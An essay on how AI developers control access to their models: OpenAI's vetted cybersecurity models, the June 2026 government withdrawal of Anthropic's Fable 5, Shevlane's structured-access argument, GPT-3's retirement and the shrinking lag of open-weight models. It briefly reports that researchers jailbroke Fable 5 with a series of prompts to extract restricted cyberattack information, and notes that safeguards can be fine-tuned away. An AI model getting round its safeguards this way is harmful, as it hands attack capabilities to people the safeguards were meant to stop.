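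The new check verified a developer's identity rather than reviewing what they were building, as OpenAI's production review had done. It mainly makes it harder for people to return after a ban. One document can verify about four organisations a year, so a spammer who loses an account every week would need about 13 people willing to lend theirs. That would put off a small-time fraudster but probably not stop an operation with hundreds of staff.

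OpenAI set tighter limits on models that can find and exploit weaknesses in software. A security team may need a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious, but a criminal can use the same attack to break in. OpenAI therefore trained separate models for this work and offered them only to people it had vetted, through a programme called Daybreak. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Changelog* listed GPT-5.6 Cyber as one of the models that "require separate approval and provisioning". Approved customers could use it, for example, to reproduce known weaknesses or to test an organisation's defences with the organisation's permission.

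In OpenAI's internal test, the vetted model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, completed 95% of advanced cybersecurity requests, while the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. Some of the gap may come from extra training, but OpenAI also deliberately made the Cyber model more permissive.

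OpenAI can offer this arrangement because it keeps both models on its own servers, which lets it give a hospital's security team help that it denies to a stranger. If it published the weights, anyone could use the Cyber model to attack other people's systems, and somebody could try to fine-tune away the standard model's refusals. OpenAI took the same approach in biology in August 2025, when it announced a special access programme that would give vetted life-science researchers a less restricted version of GPT-5.

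Defenders without approval have to use the weaker model while attackers look for other tools. OpenAI has tried to reduce this problem by approving more people. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (September 2026), it promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support for those who protect essential services.

Two months later OpenAI released an even stronger model, GPT‑6 Cyber. OpenAI said it had trained the model to find weaknesses and develop fixes while staying within limits set by the researchers using it (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). At first only a small number of approved customers could use it, because of concerns that it could "supercharge cyberattacks" in the wrong hands (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). This resembles the private beta of 2020, but the case for caution is stronger because OpenAI built GPT‑6 Cyber specifically to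 find weaknesses that people can exploit. When OpenAI restricted GPT-3, its researchers had found no successful misuse of language models.

OpenAI also brought back prior approval for some uses of its ordinary models. Under the usage policies that took effect on 20 November 2026, customers need its approval for national security, law enforcement and intelligence work. So do "model-access intermediaries", services that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) described the national security requirements as existing principles now added to the policies.

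The rule for intermediaries reflects a concern OpenAI had earlier about websites that gave strangers access to GPT-3 through an empty text box. OpenAI may find it harder to identify the people behind requests sent through an intermediary. The new rule is much narrower than the old review because it exempts applications that only use OpenAI's models to power their own features, so most developers can still launch without asking for approval.

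The same policies forbid customers from using a model's output to train a competing model. OpenAI says it is concerned that this can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

OpenAI argued in 2020 that a host could adjust access to a model that turned out to be harmful. The most dramatic change in access so far involved its competitor Anthropic, and the US government made the decision.

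Researchers at Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic, jailbroke Anthropic's new model Fable 5, using a series of prompts to get around its safeguards and obtain restricted information about cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned senior officials on 11 June. The next day the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from providing Fable 5 and its underlying model, Mythos 5, to foreign nationals. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that this was the first time the government had used such controls to stop access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

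The order covered people abroad and non-citizens in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for everyone. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to disable them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that taking the models offline was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*.

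The order showed that access to a centrally controlled model could be cut off in an evening, which no government could have done with a model users had downloaded. The pause also gave Anthropic time to change its safeguards. Two federal agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, judged the first changes inadequate and asked for more. The models became available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

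It is less clear that the withdrawal was necessary. Amodei argued that Amazon had found a narrow weakness, not a way around all the safeguards. Cybersecurity experts later wrote to the government that other leading models had the same problem. If they were right, an attacker could have switched to one of those models, and honest users lost access to Fable 5 for very little extra safety. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said, however, that the government had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had issued the order reluctantly after Amodei refused.

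The news site Semafor also reported that the government suspected a group with links to China had already used the jailbreak, but it could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

People outside the United States saw the loss of Fable 5 as a warning about depending on AI that others control. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using the model when it disappeared. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. In 2020 OpenAI's customers had only to trust that OpenAI would keep serving them and make reasonable decisions about misuse, whereas Anthropic's customers lost their service because of a decision that Anthropic opposed.

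The government withdrew models that were already available, and an administration official said that any future model more capable than Mythos would have to go through the government before release. When Anthropic's models returned in July, GPT-5.6 was on hold, and OpenAI was having daily technical discussions about whether it could release the model.

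## 2022 to 2026: what closed weights meant for researchers and rival developers

The order against Anthropic worked because users had no copies of Fable 5 of their own. Four years earlier, Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, had argued in *Structured Access* (2022) that developers should keep this kind of control over their AI systems. The paper gave GPT-3's API as an early example of how they could do it.

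### The argument for structured access

Shevlane starts from the fact that an AI model is both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and pass on the file of weights, and with the right computer they can use it to write an essay or sort social media posts. A developer can therefore hand over the file, or keep it and let people use the model only in certain ways.

Earlier discussions of responsible publication had mostly been about which information to share. Shevlane thinks sharing information selectively works badly for a technology with both good and bad uses, because anyone who knows enough to use it well can also misuse it, and people who know too little can't use it. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose replies were often offensive. The researchers published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who couldn't replace the code couldn't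 run the chatbot, while those who found a substitute online had all of it, including the offensive replies.

A developer also cannot take information back or stop recipients from sharing it. Shevlane puts the staged release of GPT-2 in this category. The smaller versions that OpenAI published first were worse at writing fake news, but also at everything else.

A developer that provides access to a model without releasing its weights can set what Shevlane calls "use controls". These can be software, such as filters, or procedures, such as vetting customers. For example, a developer that doesn't want its language model to diagnose illnesses can refuse customers who plan to use it for diagnosis, rather than remove medicine from the training text.

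Controls on use achieve little if people can alter the system or build a copy that lacks those controls. The developer also needs to control modification and reproduction, and the simplest way is to keep the weights on its own servers. Shevlane considered ways to protect a model on a user's computer, such as encrypting the weights or adding extra weights that ruin its performance if anyone changes them, but he thought this would be difficult.

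GPT-3's API had most of these features. OpenAI vetted users, banned some uses and could cut off customers who broke the rules. Developers could restrict the model further through the prompt. Shevlane describes a maths chatbot whose developer inserts each user's question below a few examples. In one example, somebody asks who the Democratic candidate was in 1996, and the chatbot replies that it only deals with maths. GPT-3 will probably follow that pattern and turn away other unrelated questions. Because OpenAI could see the prompts, it could in theory notice if the developer later removed that restriction.

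Shevlane acknowledged that OpenAI's motives were partly commercial. This does not weaken his argument, since an API gives a developer more control than a download whatever its motives. However, the argument assumes that the developer will use that control well, and OpenAI overlooked Project December for about a year.

One objection to structured access is that it gives AI companies too much power. Shevlane replied that people who download a model can use it as they like, but gain no say in how anyone else uses it. He distinguished wide access from collective decisions about access, and thought collective decisions were closer to what "democracy" means in politics. He also doubted that wide access would mainly help the weak. Employees can't use workplace surveillance software on their boss, for instance, even if anyone can download it. He proposed that governments or independent bodies set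 rules on who gets access to what.

The distinction is sound, but it does little to defend GPT-3's API as OpenAI ran it. OpenAI both wrote and interpreted the rules, so customers had no vote on them and lacked the freedom they would have had with a downloaded model. Shevlane was defending a system with outside oversight, which he admitted was still at an early stage.

### What outside researchers need

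An API is enough for the many studies that need only the model's output. Others need its weights or its activations, which are the numbers that pass between its units as it processes a text, and some need the training data.

| Research question | What the researcher needs | Did GPT-3's API provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model describe some groups of people more negatively? | Prompts and output | Yes |
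| How much more likely is "he" than "she" after a given job title? | Token probabilities | Partly, for the likeliest tokens |
| Can further training remove the safeguards? | Weights, or a fine-tuning service | Only through OpenAI's service and under its rules |
| Which parts of the network produce a particular answer? | Weights and activations | No |
| Did the training text include the test questions? | Training data | No, though the output may contain clues |

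Most researchers studying the model's output were better off with the API than they would have been with a download. A test of 1,000 questions at 300 tokens each uses 300,000 tokens, which cost $6 at OpenAI's price in January 2023. Renting sixteen graphics cards to run a downloaded copy, at $3 an hour each, would have cost $48 an hour, and someone would have had to set them up. The main obstacle for these studies was getting approval, because OpenAI's academic programme accepted few people at first.

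Researchers who want to know how a model works need its weights, because prompting shows only its outputs. With GPT-3's weights, a researcher could run the model on "The capital of France is", change the activations in one layer and see whether the next word is still "Paris". Repeating this for other layers could show where the answer comes from. With only the API, a researcher can establish that GPT-3 usually answers the question correctly, and perhaps which wordings lead to errors.

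Suresh Venkatasubramanian told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can modify and study open-weight models more freely than closed ones (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). He had advised the Biden White House on technology.

API users also couldn't be sure what they were testing, since they had to infer even the models' sizes from their answers. Someone who found one model more biased than another could not be certain how much larger it was.

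Even with the weights, outsiders would have needed GPT-3's training text to check properly how far the test questions left in it had raised the model's scores. Developers who publish weights today rarely release their training text. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) calls for "truly open source" models for science and society.

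### The retirement of GPT-3

OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists davinci, the largest, and the smaller curie, babbage and ada, along with the later versions trained to follow instructions. Microsoft planned to keep the instruction-following versions running for existing Azure customers until 14 June 2024, according to its *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*.

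OpenAI had announced the closure six months earlier in *GPT-4 API general availability*. It wanted to make better use of its computing capacity, and 97% of API use of its GPT models had moved to a newer interface designed for chat. These were reasonable grounds for a business, since sixteen graphics cards cost as much to run for a few researchers as for thousands of customers.

The closure meant that researchers could no longer repeat any experiment on GPT-3. A developer who posted *Old models are already gone* on OpenAI's forum still needed the model for "documentation tests".

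OpenAI also redirected the old names to new models, so a program that asked for "davinci" after the closure would get its answers from a replacement called davinci-002. This kept customers' applications working, but an error message would have been safer for science. Suppose a researcher tested davinci in 2021 and found that it answered 620 of 1,000 questions correctly. A colleague who ran the same program in 2024 might get 680 and suspect a mistake in the original study, when the difference came from the change of model.

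Customers who had fine-tuned GPT-3 lost their versions too. They could train new ones on the replacement models, but even with the same examples, the result would be a different model. OpenAI recognised that the move would be "challenging" and so promised support. It then scheduled davinci-002 itself to close on 28 September 2026, and its list of upcoming closures in November no longer included that model.

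OpenAI gave users of its Codex models much less time. On 20 March 2023 it announced that the models would close three days later, which was too soon to finish almost any study. One of them, code-davinci-002, is also on the list of models that closed in January 2024, so some users evidently kept access to it.

The notice periods are now longer and more predictable. In November 2026 OpenAI promised at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised ones, unless safety or legal compliance required faster action. Preview models may be retired with as little as two weeks' notice. A journal can take more than six months to review a paper, so by the time a reviewer asks for another experiment, the researcher may no longer be able to run it.

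OpenAI will shut down whisper-1, its hosted version of the speech recognition model Whisper, on 26 February 2027. But OpenAI has also published Whisper's weights, so researchers can continue to test the model or repeat old results on their own computers. They could have done the same with GPT-3 if OpenAI had published its weights, though they would have needed much more hardware.

### Proposals for deeper access

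Developers have several options between an ordinary API and a public download of model weights. In 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published the plan *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. According to SmarterX, which writes about AI for businesses, developers would start with a monitored API and widen access in stages, up to a full release of the weights, but only when the evidence supported it.

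GPT-3 would have been a good candidate for this plan because, by March 2022, OpenAI had 21 months of evidence about its use. But any company that adopts the plan must decide what evidence is enough to justify the last stage, and OpenAI never decided this for GPT-3.

Shevlane had proposed ways to let researchers look inside a model without giving them a copy. Researchers could write a program to analyse the model's activations and send it to the developer, who would run it and return the results. Developers could also give more direct access to trusted researchers who agreed not to share anything that would help others rebuild the model. Shevlane wasn't sure how much detail would be safe to reveal. Results for whole layers reveal less about the model than results for single units, but may be less useful.

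These arrangements would have allowed much more research on GPT-3, but would not necessarily have made it easier for critics to do that research, since the company selling the model would still have chosen the researchers. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had trouble getting even ordinary access in 2020. Shevlane suggested a central organisation that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who could use them. He also thought governments could require a minimum level of access for research. An independent host would be more willing to admit critics. It could also keep old models running after their developers lost interest, if someone paid for the hardware.

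### From two years behind to four months

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and nobody offered a model of the same size for download until 2022. *GPT-Free*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that EleutherAI had come closest with GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model released in February 2022.

In early May 2022, Meta announced OPT-175B, which had 175 billion parameters, the same as GPT-3. Researchers had to request access to it, but anyone could download the smaller versions. Meta added a 66-billion-parameter model to these later that month, and The Decoder's *Meta releases largest open source AI language model to date* (2022) reported that the full model was still available only on request.

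BLOOM was the first model of GPT-3's size that anyone could download. BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers coordinated by the AI company Hugging Face, released it in July 2022. It had 176 billion parameters, and its licence banned certain harmful uses.

The lag was therefore 24 months for approved researchers and 26 months for everyone else. These figures compare only the models' sizes. A model with as many parameters as GPT-3 may write worse text or answer fewer questions correctly, so the lag in ability may have been longer.

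In September 2026 Mozilla estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, which is about a sixth of the lag for GPT-3. It also cited an estimate of four months from the research institute Epoch AI. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but Epoch AI's similar figure makes Mozilla's estimate more credible.

Mozilla based its estimate on the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. It calculated that this length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, which means it grew by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, in 4.4 months. If the best closed model completes a 12-hour task in half its attempts, an open model 4.4 months behind can complete a task of about 7 hours equally often. The difference is large enough to matter to a company choosing a model for long programming jobs, but it doesn't last long.

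This also shortens the time during which closed weights can prevent misuse. For GPT-3, that was about two years, which gave OpenAI time to study how people misused it. The gap measured in 2026 would give a developer only about four months on average, though possibly longer for a particular dangerous skill that open models lack.

### Did closed weights slow rivals?

Large companies could train their own models without GPT-3's weights, so the two-year lag does not mean that OpenAI held back its competitors by two years. AI21 Labs began selling access to a 178-billion-parameter model in August 2021, 15 months after the GPT-3 paper, and DeepMind described the 280-billion-parameter Gopher that December. Both companies kept their weights private, so neither model shortened the wait for downloadable weights.

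The weights would have been much more useful to universities and small companies, which could have rented hardware to run GPT-3 but could not have paid to train it. They had to wait for someone else to pay to train a similar model. Meta and BigScience then repeated much of OpenAI's work, though Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* put the carbon footprint of training OPT-175B at a seventh of GPT-3's.

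Weights are also less useful to a company for overtaking a model's developer than for using the model. They contain no record of which training attempts failed, or of how to train a better model. Meta published a log of the bugs, failures and breakthroughs in its three months of training OPT-175B. A rival might have learned more from OpenAI's equivalent notes than from GPT-3's weights.

Other developers could learn the main lesson of GPT-3 without its weights. The GPT-3 paper described the model's design and the sources of its training text, and its results for eight model sizes showed that larger versions did better on many tasks. The API then showed that customers would pay for such a model.

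This makes Karen Hao's view that OpenAI itself spurred its rivals plausible, especially for companies like AI21 Labs, which launched a very similar service a year later. Her view is harder to apply to Google. According to *GPT-Free*, Google published the code for Switch Transformer, a sparse model with 1.6 trillion parameters, in 2021, so it was already interested in very large models. Google also sold language software, so it knew such software could make money. The effects of the API and the GPT-3 paper are difficult to separate because the two appeared within about two weeks of each other.

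In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, Altman suggested that publishing weights could hold rivals back. He proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and he wanted to do it before Stability AI or another company did. He thought such a release "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and would make it harder for new projects to get funding. The email became public in *Musk v. Altman* and is quoted in Willison (2026).

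Free models could discourage new developers, because an investor may see little point in paying $10 million to train a model when customers can download an equally good one for nothing. OpenAI did not publish a language model for almost three more years, so it never tested this idea with GPT-3's successors. But Meta published a series of strong models, beginning in 2023, and start-ups such as France's Mistral still raised money and released their own, so any such effect did not last long.

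The email also complicates OpenAI's public explanation for restricting GPT-3, because its chief executive was willing to publish a model of similar ability two years after the company had cited misuse as a reason for the API. The quoted passage is about competition and does not mention misuse. It is only part of one email, and Altman may have dealt with safety elsewhere, but it suggests that by late 2022 he no longer thought a model like GPT-3 was too dangerous to download.

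### OpenAI's changing view of openness

OpenAI's leaders came to disagree about whether openness had been a mistake. In March 2023, just after the company released GPT-4 without revealing its size or how it was trained, Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so freely. He expected AI to become extremely powerful and thought it would then be unwise to open-source it, an argument he had made privately in January 2016. But he said that in 2023 competition was a more important reason for secrecy than safety.

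In January 2025 Altman took nearly the opposite position. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just published the weights of a strong reasoning model, R1, and a Reddit user asked whether OpenAI would release weights too. Altman replied that OpenAI had "been on the wrong side of history here" and needed a different strategy. In the full answer, which Willison quoted, Altman added that some colleagues disagreed and that the matter was not OpenAI's highest priority. Many headlines used the first part of the answer, but what OpenAI did next fit the second part better.

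On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a permissive licence. They were its first language models with public weights since it released the full GPT-2 five years and nine months earlier. Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here* reported that OpenAI had delayed the models several times for more safety tests and did not publish their training data or code. The larger model can run on a single graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one can run on a good laptop.

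OpenAI kept its main business when it released the open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Brockman called them "complementary to our other products", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns to open source roots with new models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b*. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, noted that OpenAI was still keeping its most valuable technology to itself. The company has since published some specialised models, including one that helps developers classify unsafe content and another, described in AlternativeTo's *OpenAI releases Privacy Filter*, that finds and removes personal details in text. Customers have had to use the servers of OpenAI or its cloud partners for its strongest models.

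OpenAI's position in 2026 is less clear. In July, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson said open source was part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework that the company had not described in detail. The spokesperson also said progress in Chinese open-weight models was not an argument against openness. OpenAI more firmly opposed distillation, in which one company trains a model on the output of another's.

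Two days later OpenAI signed an open letter in favour of open weights, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google, Meta and Nvidia also signed, but Anthropic did not. The signatories accepted that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified copies may be hard to trace. They argued that relying on a few closed models was also dangerous, because outsiders might not notice when one failed, and they asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported OpenAI's signature the next day.

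OpenAI can support a national framework and oppose premature restrictions without contradicting itself, because it has not said exactly what the framework should contain and the letter does not say when a restriction stops being premature. Signing the letter therefore commits the company to very little. But by signing, OpenAI publicly accepted that closed models are not automatically safer, which was much less clear from its explanation of the API in 2020.

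Altman was more specific in October. Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese summary of his interview with POLITICO, reported that he wanted limits and tests only for the most advanced models. He opposed requiring licences for models a generation or two behind, even if leaving them unlicensed allowed some harm. He also considered it unacceptable for one laboratory in San Francisco to control the technology and hand out its benefits. He was criticising Anthropic, but OpenAI's critics had made a similar complaint about GPT-3.

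### The weights OpenAI never published

None of these changes led OpenAI to publish GPT-3's weights. Even one of the smallest versions has "non-open weights", according to Epoch AI's database entry *GPT-3 Medium*. That model has 350 million parameters, which take up about 0.7 gigabytes and would fit on a phone.

After gpt-oss came out, a user of OpenAI's forum asked the company to release text-davinci-003, a late version of GPT-3 that it had shut down in January 2024. In *Request*, the user argued that the model no longer had commercial value but was important to the history of AI. OpenAI had trained it partly on people's judgments of which answers were better. Developers later used this method widely, and researchers could learn more about its effects if they had the model's weights.

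The reasons OpenAI gave in 2020 for keeping GPT-3's weights private are difficult to defend today. GPT-3 has earned nothing from the API since OpenAI ended access to it, and its size was never a reason to withhold the weights. The misuse argument is also weak, because OpenAI has since published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a far more capable model whose safeguards users can remove by fine-tuning.

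OpenAI may have other reasons for withholding GPT-3's weights. Authors and publishers have sued it for training models on their work without permission, and anyone with the weights could search without limit for passages the model had memorised. The weights might also reveal personal details from the training text. These are reasonable concerns for a company facing lawsuits, but they have little to do with spam or disinformation.
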